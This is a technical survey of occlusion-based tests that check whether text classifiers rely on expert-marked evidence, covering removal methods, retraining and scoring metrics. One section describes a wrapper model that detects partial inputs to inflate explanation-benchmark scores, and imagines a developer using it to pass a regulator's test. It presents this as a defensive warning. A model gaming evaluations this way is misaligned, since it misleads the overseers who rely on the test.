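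An interaction term captures this difference. It is the rise from restoring both sentences minus the rises from restoring each alone. For the first classifier, it is 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.26 = −0.21, and for the second it is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.27. A negative term means redundancy and a positive one means dependence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested measures of this kind on a classifier with planted redundant words. Interaction indices that average over many combinations recovered the redundancy, while a Bayesian method did not. The experiment supports using these indices only for redundant evidence, because the planted cases of the other types did not work as intended.

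Exact Shapley values soon require too many model runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which calculates them for documents retrieved to answer a question, finds them feasible only for small numbers of documents. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average over a random sample of orders. For 20 marked sentences, 100 orders would take about 2,000 runs instead of more than a million. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces computation by having a language model score how well each source supports each key point of an answer, then basing the value of a set of sources on the best score for each point. This works well for dividing credit among overlapping sources, but it cannot replace an occlusion test because it measures what the sources support, not what the answering model used.

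For most tests, it makes sense to remove all the marked sentences together for the main result, and each one alone to help interpret that result. This takes *m* + 1 runs for *m* marked sentences, in addition to the run on the full text. With ten or fewer marked sentences, testing every combination is often practical too.

### Fidelity curves

Carton and colleagues developed a cheaper way to look for redundancy and dependence in long rationales. They gradually shrink the rationale at random and plot the effect on sufficiency and comprehensiveness in what they call fidelity curves:

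1. Choose a fraction between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.05.
2. Pick that fraction of the marked tokens at random and treat them as unmarked.
3. Run the classifier on the tokens still marked, to measure sufficiency.
4. Run it on all the other text, including the tokens from step 2, to measure comprehensiveness.
5. Repeat with several random selections, average the scores, and plot them against the fraction.

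As the fraction rises, the text in step 3 loses evidence and the text in step 4 regains it. The benefit appeal illustrates the effect on comprehensiveness, using whole sentences instead of tokens. At a fraction of 0, both marked sentences are missing and the drop is 0.30. At 0.5, one of them is back, and the average drop is 0.045 for the first classifier and 0.285 for the second. At 1, both are back and the drop is 0. If the sentences contributed independently, the curve would be a straight line, with a drop of 0.15 at 0.5. The first classifier's drop is well below that because the sentences are redundant, and the second's is well above it because they depend on each other.

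Carton and colleagues interpret the two curves together:

| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Fast drop | Fast drop | Most tokens are predictive on their own, and few are superfluous |
| Redundancy | Slow drop | Fast drop | The tokens left in the rationale are still enough, and so are a few in the other text |
| Irrelevance | Slow drop | Slow drop | Most tokens make no difference in either text |
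| Dependency | Fast drop | Slow drop | Tokens work only together, so losing a few does harm and restoring a few does little good |

Carton and colleagues drew the curves for RoBERTa on six datasets. The rationales for full film reviews, review snippets, and personal attacks on Wikipedia showed redundancy, and those for full reviews showed the most. This is plausible, since a reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so more than once. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, which involve comparing two texts, the curves mostly indicated dependency. For FEVER's rationales, both scores dropped quickly. They describe this as irrelevance, but in their own table this pattern indicates brevity, which also fits FEVER's single-passage rationales better.

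They caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions. Random removal also leaves broken sentences, which may cause part of a fast drop in sufficiency. This is another reason to work with whole sentences in long documents.

### Keeping only the rationale

In the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the marked attack was enough for the prediction but not needed for it. A word can also be needed without being enough. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "I hate women". In a good hate speech detector, the word "women" should be needed for the prediction, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be enough, because merely mentioning women is harmless.

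To measure both properties, Balkır and colleagues replaced parts of a sentence with text from a language model. A word's necessity is roughly the share of cases in which replacing it, sometimes along with other words, changes the prediction. Its sufficiency is the share in which the prediction stays the same when only other words change. In their results, the two scores for words naming a group correspond to different kinds of false alarm, which a single importance score would not separate. When such a word has high sufficiency, a detector is likely to flag harmless sentences such as "I live with two [women]". When it has low necessity, the detector is likely to flag abuse of things that are not protected groups, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

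Removing an expert-marked rationale and then keeping it alone can give four combinations of results:

| | The rationale alone keeps the prediction (sufficient) | The rationale alone does not keep it (not sufficient) |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it changes the prediction (necessary)** | The classifier relies on the marked evidence and needs little else | The classifier combines the marked evidence with unmarked text |
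| **Removing it does not change the prediction (not necessary)** | The marked evidence is enough, but so is something else, such as a repeated fact, a shortcut or a default label | The prediction comes from unmarked text |

A classifier can legitimately need a sentence that experts did not mark. If the classifier's confidence in the appeal example fell when it was given only sentences 3 and 7, it might be missing the claimant's occupation in sentence 1 or the name of the benefits office. Adding the unmarked sentences back one at a time would help to show which.

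The outcome also depends on what counts as a change. Without sentences 3 and 7, the classifier still predicts "approved", with a confidence of 0.60. The pair is therefore necessary if a 0.30 drop in confidence counts as a change, but not if the label has to change. The tester should choose this standard before running the test.

### Questions that should need two facts

Whether redundancy is a fault depends on the task. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, contrast two examples. Either of two sentences is enough to support the FEVER claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages: one says that she married four times, and the other describes how her marriages ended. A classifier that can use either is working well. But a MultiRC question about what we see as lightning requires two sentences together, one saying that electrons are discharged and the next saying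 that this is what we see. Even so, a model that based each MultiRC prediction on a single sentence reached 66.8% accuracy, close to the 67.7% of an ordinary BERT classifier that had access to the whole text. Neither was much better than always choosing the more common label, which gives 57.2%.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a removal test designed for such cases. In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A good model finds the year 1947 in one fact and uses it to pick out India in another. A bad model looks for any country with a date of independence, and still answers correctly if the text mentions only one such country.

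Trivedi and colleagues run the model once without each of the two facts and keep the more confident answer. If that answer is correct, the model did not need to connect the facts. Averaging the two removals would not expose the bad model well, because removing the fact about India, which contains the answer, does a lot of harm and can make the model seem to rely on both facts. For questions with more facts, they try every way of dividing the facts into two groups and remove each group in turn. They count the question as solvable without connecting the facts if any division gives the right answer. *m* facts can be divided in 2^(*m* − 1) − 1 ways, which is 3 for three facts and 15 for five.

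On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet had an F1 score of 71.9 out of 100, but only 17.5 points came from connecting facts. A much simpler earlier model got roughly as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement came from exploiting one fact at a time. The results changed little when the researchers first trained the models on a small number of texts with missing facts, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs did not cause the results. The researchers also tested a model that could read only one paragraph at a time and so could not connect them. As expected, its score was nearly the same with and without the removals.

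Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. This matters more for today's language models, which know much more. Without any passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of Jain and Vedam's HotpotQA questions correctly. Lei and Liu found that 18–22% of questions were still answered correctly from a text that officially lacked the necessary evidence. Running the model with both facts removed helps the tester identify such questions and report them separately.

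## Telling lost evidence apart from damaged text

Removing sentences 3 and 7 from the benefit appeal removes the marked evidence but also leaves a shorter text with a gap in it. The classifier learned from complete appeals, so the shortened one may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 may then come from the unusual text rather than the missing evidence. This possibility is the main technical objection to occlusion tests.

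In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for images. Their network correctly labeled 76.68% of the photographs in a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived the removal, so the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

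Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the objection more carefully. They accept that, for one trained model, the change to the input caused the drop. But people take the drop to show how the model learned to use evidence, and on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random numbers that set the model's starting weights. They imagine a classifier trained on single words with positive or negative labels. If the tester replaces the word with a blank symbol, the classifier receives an input that never occurred in its training. Every word's score then depends on an output that the classifier had no data to learn.

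Carton and colleagues saw signs of this in real classifiers. As they trained RoBERTa, its accuracy soon stabilized, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept changing considerably. A second version of the benefit classifier, trained on the same appeals from different starting weights, might also score the full appeal 0.90 but the shortened one 0.75. A developer can check for this by repeating the test on classifiers from several training runs.

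### Drops that are too large or too small

Damaged text can shift a classifier's confidence in a particular direction. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) imagines a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting the last word of "It's a masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which this classifier labels negative because it is ungrammatical. Occlusion would therefore make almost every word of a positive sentence seem important, but almost no word of a negative one. A legal classifier could have a similar bias about length. If most short appeals in its training data were dismissed, any removal would lower its confidence in "approved".

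*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that classified "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a confidence of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, a symbol that normally fills unused space in an input, lowered the confidence to 0.890.

Both examples involve removing part of a sentence, and removing whole sentences avoids the worst of this damage. The amount of text removed also matters. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting one token lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of the larger loss must come from missing information, but removing the text an expert marked still leaves a much stranger input when it is half of the document than when it is two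 sentences.

Confidence can also stay high when it should fall. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the words that seemed least important to a model, as long as its prediction stayed the same. This left an average of 2.3 words in questions about a passage, 2.3 in questions about an image, and 1.5 in the second sentence of pairs whose logical relation the model had to judge. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

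People did much worse with the shortened examples than with the full ones. Crowd workers saw either the full or the shortened version of 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on questions about a passage, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on questions about an image. When they compared the shortened examples with randomly shortened ones of the same length, they showed little preference for either.

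Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach models to give nonsense low confidence. They searched for such remnants and left the passage, image or first sentence intact, so an expert's removals will rarely produce anything so extreme. But their result does make high confidence after a removal harder to interpret. If a classifier still had a confidence of 0.88 in "approved" without the marked evidence, it might have found good reasons elsewhere in the appeal, or it might be overconfident about incomplete appeals.

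### Four ways to remove a sentence

The tester can delete a sentence, cover it with blank symbols, or replace it with other text. Each method distorts the appeal differently, for example when applied to sentence 7 ("The assessor wrote that report without examining her").

| Method | What takes the place of sentence 7 | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | Nothing | References break, the text gets shorter and later sentences move up |
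| Mask or padding tokens | A row of blank symbols | Length and position stay the same, but the classifier may never have seen such a row |
| Neutral filler | "The assessor works on the second floor." | The filler may be out of place, or may count as evidence itself |
| Text from a language model | "The assessor saw her only on paper." | The text is fluent but may restore the evidence or invent new evidence |

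**Deletion** is the simplest method, and its result is easy to inspect. But deleting sentence 7 from the benefit appeal makes a pronoun misleading. Sentence 8, which begins "She lives with her husband", now follows a sentence about the office's assessor, so "she" seems to mean the assessor. An expert who reads the shortened text can catch such errors and replace the pronoun with "the claimant". The tester should then make the same change in the full text, so that the two versions differ only in the evidence.

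**Blank symbols** keep every other word in its place. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) argue for padding tokens because developers add them to training texts regardless of content, so the model learns that they mean nothing. But padding normally follows the text, and the comma example suggests a model may react to it in the middle. The alternative is the mask token, which stands for a hidden word while a language model such as BERT learns to fill gaps. Kim and colleagues rejected it because a classifier never sees it during its own training.

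Hase and colleagues tested that assumption. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The two best methods were blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token, perhaps because the mask token appeared so often in these models' pretraining. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zeros than with the mask token. Every method removed the same tokens, so these differences come from the method of removal. The ranking may not hold for models pretrained without a mask token.

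**Neutral filler** keeps the length and grammar normal, but few sentences are neutral in context. A remark about which floor the assessor works on would be strange in an appeal. "The assessor wrote that report in April" would fit better, but removing the criticism makes the report seem sound, which favors refusal. Replacing sentence 3 with "The claimant attended a hospital appointment" would keep a word that the classifier may associate with successful appeals. It is safer to use several fillers, have the expert check each one, and average the results.

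**A language model** can write replacements automatically. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues had BERT suggest words for a gap, ran the classifier with each, and averaged the results according to how likely BERT considered each word:

*p*(label | text without word) = Σ *p*(candidate | rest of text) × *p*(label | text with candidate)

One candidate to replace the comma in "clearly, great fun" was "not". It lowered the classifier's confidence to 0.457, but BERT gave it a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affected the average. Across 500 examples, words that people had labeled neutral had an average importance of 0.053 by this method and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that padding exaggerates the importance of neutral words.

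Pham and colleagues offer a less favorable explanation for low scores. BERT guessed the original word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it often restored the word that was supposed to be removed. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The word's importance score was therefore almost zero for any classifier, and remained so when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer. Neutral words are often easy to guess too. The same could happen with a whole sentence. A capable language model that reads the rest of an appeal might well infer that the claimant has a medical problem and write a new finding saying so.

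A replacement can also bring in opposing evidence. Harbecke and Alt had BERT replace "forced" in a review that called a film "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The suggestions included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and the classifier labeled the review positive when they were used. The high importance of "forced" therefore came partly from the praise that replaced it. The importance scores from replacement also differed considerably from the deletion scores, with correlations of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, averaging over generated text was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

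The method used to remove words can determine which explanation scores best. Pham and colleagues scored explanations by how quickly the classifier's confidence fell as they removed the most important words. The best-scoring explanations were based on the same removal method as the test, whether that was deleting words or letting BERT replace them. An expert's marks aren't biased toward either method in this way, because the expert chose them by reading the text.

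For sentence-level evidence, I would be wary of any result that depends on one method, so I would report deletion alongside at least one method that preserves length, such as replacing the words with blank symbols. If both lower the confidence in "approved" to about 0.60, neither the shorter length nor the blank symbols alone can explain both drops. Removing sentences the experts did not mark, in the same ways, gives a further, partial check.

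### Raising the scores on purpose

A developer can also exploit the difference between full and partial texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier to show how. The wrapper contains a second model that detects whether an input is a full text, an explanation alone, or a text without its explanation. It then acts as follows:

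1. For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
2. For an explanation alone, it gives the original label a confidence of 1.
3. For a text without its explanation, it gives the original label a confidence of 0.

On film reviews, with explanations from attention weights, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score on full reviews stayed at 92.4. Even for randomly chosen words, which explain nothing, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best method achieved without the wrapper.

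The experiment shows that good predictions on full texts place almost no limit on what a model does with partial ones, though it doesn't suggest that ordinary classifiers behave like this. That matters if a regulator or customer uses an occlusion test to decide whether to accept a classifier. A developer with enough expert-marked documents could train a similar wrapper to give uncertain predictions whenever the marked evidence is missing, while the classifier underneath relied on the name of the benefits office. Removing unmarked text would expose a wrapper that reacts to any gap, but not one that detects which sentences are missing. The tester should therefore keep the test documents and the method of removal secret, and inspect the whole system where possible.

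### Retraining after removal

The best-known remedy is to make partial texts familiar by training a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". With expert marks, it would work like this:

1. Experts mark the evidence in both the training and the test documents.
2. The tester removes the marked evidence from all of them.
3. The tester trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training documents, several times, because results vary between runs.
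4. The tester measures its accuracy on the altered test documents.
5. The tester repeats the procedure with randomly chosen text in place of the marked evidence.

Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to short film reviews, ranking words by the effect of deleting each one individually. Accuracy was 92.6% on full texts. It fell to 74.6% when they removed the top 10% of words and retrained, but only to 89.2% when they removed random words instead. Unfamiliar input cannot easily explain this gap of almost 15 points, because the new models had been trained on shortened reviews. The top-ranked words carried information that the remaining words could not replace.

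Redundant evidence can hide the effect of removing a word, even after retraining. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore removed words in stages. After each stage they retrained the model and ranked the remaining words again, so a word could rise in the ranking once its substitute was gone. They tested four ranking methods on eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Experts' marks aren't re-ranked after each stage, so the expert has to mark all the redundant evidence at the start.

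The main drawback of retraining, as Hsia and colleagues object, is that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how the two models can differ. Each data point had 16 values, of which only four carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, but a retrained model lost no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result.

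It was wrong about the data but right that the original model depended on the 12 uninformative values. In their formula, all 16 values share some random noise, and a model of the kind they used gives weight to those 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. The retrained model learned to predict without them.

When researchers use ROAR to test an explanation method, the original model at least determines what they remove. An expert marks the evidence without consulting any model, so the deployed classifier plays no part in the test. Suppose one benefit classifier relies on medical evidence and another relies on the name of the office. If both learned from the same appeals, retraining without the marked evidence gives exactly the same result for both. That result shows how well the unmarked text can predict the label, as it did when Zaidan and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews without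 the highlighted phrases. It can warn researchers that shortcuts may be available, but it can't show whether the deployed classifier uses them.

Song, Cha and Seo describe another problem with ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026). They blurred the maps that explanation methods produce for images. Blurring adds no information about the model, yet one form of it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, seemingly because using blurred maps to choose pixels removes connected areas. On photographs of birds, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Removing scattered words and removing whole sentences may differ in a similar way, so any text removed for comparison should come in pieces of the same size as the evidence.

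Retraining can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Namazov and colleagues compared MaRC and ISR, which extract the passages behind predictions about human rights cases. With the original classifier, MaRC had a comprehensiveness of 0.78 and ISR had 0.62, both adjusted for the classifier's output when all the text is hidden. With retraining, ISR did better. MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß designed, searches for passages whose replacement with padding lowers the classifier's confidence. It therefore optimizes almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures with the original classifier, which may partly explain the reversal.

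### Training on the evidence alone

Carton and colleagues used retraining differently, to separate missing information from unfamiliar form. They compared the accuracy of three versions of RoBERTa on each of six datasets:

| Training text | Test text | What the accuracy reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Normal performance |
| Full | Rationale only | Missing text and unfamiliar form together |
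| Rationale only | Rationale only | Missing text in a familiar form |

They expected the first version to be the most accurate, but one of the others was more accurate in four of the six datasets. In e-SNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, the ordinary model did much worse on the marked words alone, but a model trained on such words did better than one trained on full texts. The marked words therefore contained enough information, but the ordinary model couldn't use them well in that form. In MultiRC, which asks whether an answer to a question is true, the ordinary model became more accurate on the marked words alone while its confidence in its original predictions fell, so a drop in confidence doesn't always mean that the model is performing worse.

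The experts' marks can reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when the sentences were unrelated. A model trained on the marked words could learn to predict the label partly from how many there are. Removing the marked words can also reveal the label if the blank symbols that replace them show how much the expert marked. Hsia and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the explanation is a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. Such schemes got top scores from a separate model trained on partly masked texts to judge explanations.

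A tester can make the same comparison for documents without their rationales. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate on full appeals and 70% accurate without the marked evidence, and a new classifier trained on appeals without that evidence reaches 80%. The unmarked text supports an accuracy of at least 80%, so missing information accounts for at most 5 of the 15 points lost. The first classifier may have lost the other 10 because the altered texts were odd, or because it relied on the marked evidence and never learned the substitutes that the second one found. The test is meant to detect this reliance, but the three accuracies cannot separate it from the effect of odd text.

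### Training on partly masked text from the start

If the deployed classifier has already learned from incomplete texts, the tester can remove evidence without training another model. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers this way by adding a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Average accuracy on full texts fell by only 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods of removal almost disappeared.

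Comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points out of 100 when they searched for explanations at random. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores of ordinary models. That is probably part of the reason, but the training also changes what a model relies on, because a model that has to predict from a few random words learns to use whatever is left. If a copy of the benefit appeal lacks sentences 3 and 7 but still has the label "approved", the classifier learns to predict that label from the claimant's nineteen years with one employer or the name of the office. This training could therefore strengthen shortcuts.

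Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible about the nonsensical remnants. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, and the shortest question that preserved a model's answer about a passage grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. The improvement was smaller for the other two tasks. Five words are still often too few for a sensible question, so the fine-tuning only partly removed the overconfidence.

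*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines masked training with Madsen and colleagues' staged removal. The method masks the most important tokens, ranks the rest again, and repeats until no tokens are left. At each stage, a separate check tests whether the masked text is still in-distribution for the model. The ranking counts as faithful only if performance is lower than when random tokens are masked. An expert-evidence test could use the same check and reject any document that fails it once the marked sentences are masked. Because the model is not retrained between stages, the method, unlike ROAR, also works for a single document.

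This approach avoids the main problem with retraining only if the developer deploys the model trained with masking. Otherwise, the test again evaluates a different model from the one people use.

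## Scoring confidence changes and label flips

However the tester removes the evidence, the classifier produces two outputs for each document, one for the full text and one for the shortened text. The tester can score the difference by how far the confidence moved or by whether the predicted label changed. These two measures often give different results. In the benefit appeal, confidence drops by a large amount, but the predicted label stays the same.

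### The basic formulas

Let *x* be the full text, *r* the rationale and *ŷ* the label that the classifier predicts on the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *r* alone)

The confidence drop for any other removal, such as a single sentence, is calculated the same way as comprehensiveness. In the appeal, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If the classifier had a confidence of 0.82 when given only sentences 3 and 7, sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone almost reproduces the prediction. Carton and colleagues subtract the difference from 1 so that higher is better, and would report 0.92. Sufficiency scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers use the same version.

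A third score averages the drop over several removal sizes. Its name is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(*K* + 1) × Σ [*p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without its *k* most important parts)], for *k* = 0 to *K*

The term for *k* = 0 is always zero because nothing has been removed. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, removes one word at a time, up to ten.

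AOPC needs an order of importance, so it suits expert marks only if the expert also ranks them. Suppose the expert ranks sentence 3 above sentence 7. The drops after removing neither sentence, the first and then both are 0, 0.04 and 0.30, so AOPC is 0.34/3, or about 0.11. For the second classifier described earlier, which needs both sentences to reach high confidence, the drops are 0, 0.28 and 0.30, and AOPC is about 0.19. Both classifiers lose 0.30 when the whole rationale is removed, but their AOPC values differ because AOPC also depends on whether one piece of evidence can replace another. It is therefore better to also report the drop for each number of sentences removed.

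### Negative values and clipping

A negative comprehensiveness score means the classifier became more confident when the rationale was removed. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. But the score may be negative simply because the removed text contained opposing evidence, the prediction was wrong, or the change was noise around zero.

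Sufficiency can also be negative, when the classifier is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole document. DeYoung and colleagues measured −0.138 for one way of choosing words from clinical trial reports, and −0.154 for another on questions about Wikipedia articles. Both classifiers performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47, so their extra confidence is weak evidence that the words were well chosen.

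Carton and colleagues clip negative differences to zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. They found similar overall trends without clipping. In a test with expert marks, however, clipping can hide the effect of opposing evidence, whose removal should raise confidence. It can also make noise look like an effect. If removing unmarked text lowers confidence by 0.04 in half of the documents and raises it by 0.04 in the other half, the average drop is zero, but the clipped average is 0.02. Drops from removing marked evidence are mostly positive, so clipping changes them less, and the gap between marked and unmarked text looks smaller than it is. Dividing by the null difference, the drop when all the text is removed, doesn't correct this.

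### Which label to track

All three scores are relative to the label the classifier predicted. Nguyen chose this label because the correct one is usually unknown when a classifier is in use. But an expert marks evidence for or against the *correct* label, so when the classifier is wrong, evidence marked "supports" opposes the predicted label, and vice versa.

Suppose a weaker classifier predicts "dismissed" for the benefit appeal with a confidence of 0.70. Removing sentences 3 and 7, which support approval, raises that confidence to 0.85 and lowers the confidence in "approved" from 0.30 to 0.15. The classifier therefore treated the sentences as evidence for approval but gave them too little weight. Measuring the drop in confidence in the predicted label gives −0.15, which could be mistaken for a failure to use them.

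Averaging over right and wrong predictions mixes these opposite signs. The table shows invented averages for 100 appeals after all the evidence for the correct label is removed.

| Prediction on the full text | Appeals | Average drop in the predicted label | Average drop in the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | 20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

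The overall figure of 0.14 describes neither group. A tester with expert marks also has the correct labels, and so can report the two rows separately. For the wrong predictions, the drop in confidence in the correct label helps explain the error. A clearly positive drop means other text outweighed the evidence. A drop near zero suggests the classifier did not use the evidence, and a negative drop suggests it counted the evidence against the correct label.

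Nguyen found another reason to separate right predictions from wrong ones. She showed crowd workers texts with ten highlighted words and asked them to guess what the classifier had predicted. In a task with two religious newsgroups, she compared highlighting the words whose omission mattered most with highlighting random words. On texts from one newsgroup that the classifier had labelled correctly, workers guessed right 65% of the time with the important words and 66% with random ones, apparently because they could guess from the text itself. On texts from the same newsgroup that the classifier had labelled wrongly, the figures were 75% and 51%. Highlighting the important words helped only where the workers' own reading of the text would have misled them.

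With more than two labels, the confidence that one label loses can go to any of the others, so the drop in the predicted label's confidence no longer determines the rise in the correct label's, and the tester has to record both. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) also compares all the label probabilities before and after a removal, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure detects a shift between any labels, but it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish supporting from opposing evidence.

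### Probability or log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Removing the evidence from the benefit appeal lowers the odds from 9 to 1.5, which divides them by 6. The same division has very different effects on classifiers that start from other confidences:

| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after | Confidence drop | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
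| 0.99 | 99 | 16.5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |

The drop in log-odds is log 6, or about 1.79, in every row. This scale fits the way many classifiers combine evidence. In a logistic regression that counts words, for example, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and deleting the word subtracts that amount whatever else the document contains.

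With two labels, a flip occurs when the drop in log-odds is larger than the starting log-odds. The starting log-odds are 2.20 at a confidence of 0.90 and only 1.10 at 0.75, so a drop of 1.79 flips the prediction made at 0.75 but not the one made at 0.90. The number of flips therefore depends on the starting margin as well as on reliance on the evidence. A classifier with low confidence on every input will have many flips even if it relies on the evidence no more than a confident one does.

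Nguyen found that this effect was strong in a neural network that classified film reviews. She compared the network's starting confidence with the share of words she had to delete before the label changed. With the most accurate ways of choosing words, the rank correlation was about 0.81, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the reviews identically. The correlation between starting confidence and AOPC was about −0.87, so more confident predictions tended to have smaller drops in probability.

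Log-odds, however, can exaggerate small changes when confidence is close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a drop of 2.30 in log-odds, larger than the drop in the benefit appeal, although no user would notice it. If the software rounds a confidence to exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite. Log-odds are still better for comparing reliance across documents, so a tester should calculate them from the classifier's unrounded scores and also report the probabilities, which show how much the removal matters to someone using the output.

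### What calibration changes

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, is still the most popular. It divides the network's raw scores, called logits, by a single positive number *T*, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident.

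The developer chooses *T* on correctly labeled documents held out from training, so that the adjusted probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. For one classifier of film reviews, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The method also works when only the probabilities are available, because raising them to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

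With two labels, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by *T*. If the same *T* applies before and after the removal, the drop in log-odds is also divided by *T* and keeps its sign. The drop in probability keeps its sign too, because probability rises with log-odds. A confidence of 0.50 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.50, so scaling changes no predicted labels and neither creates nor removes flips.

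The *size* of a drop in probability can change a lot. This table adds a second invented appeal, whose predicted label starts with a probability close to 1, and applies a temperature of 2.

| Removal | Original confidences | Drop | Confidences at *T* = 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit appeal, marked sentences | 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 to 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Benefit appeal, unmarked sentences | 0.90 to 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.72 | 0.03 |
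| Second appeal, marked sentences | 0.999 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.97 to 0.63 | 0.34 |

Scaling reduces the drop in the benefit appeal and increases it in the second appeal, so the two appeals change order. Removing marked sentences causes ten times the drop of removing unmarked ones before scaling, and about seven times after. In log-odds, both the order and the ratio stay the same. Drops in probability from two studies are therefore hard to compare if only one study calibrated its classifier.

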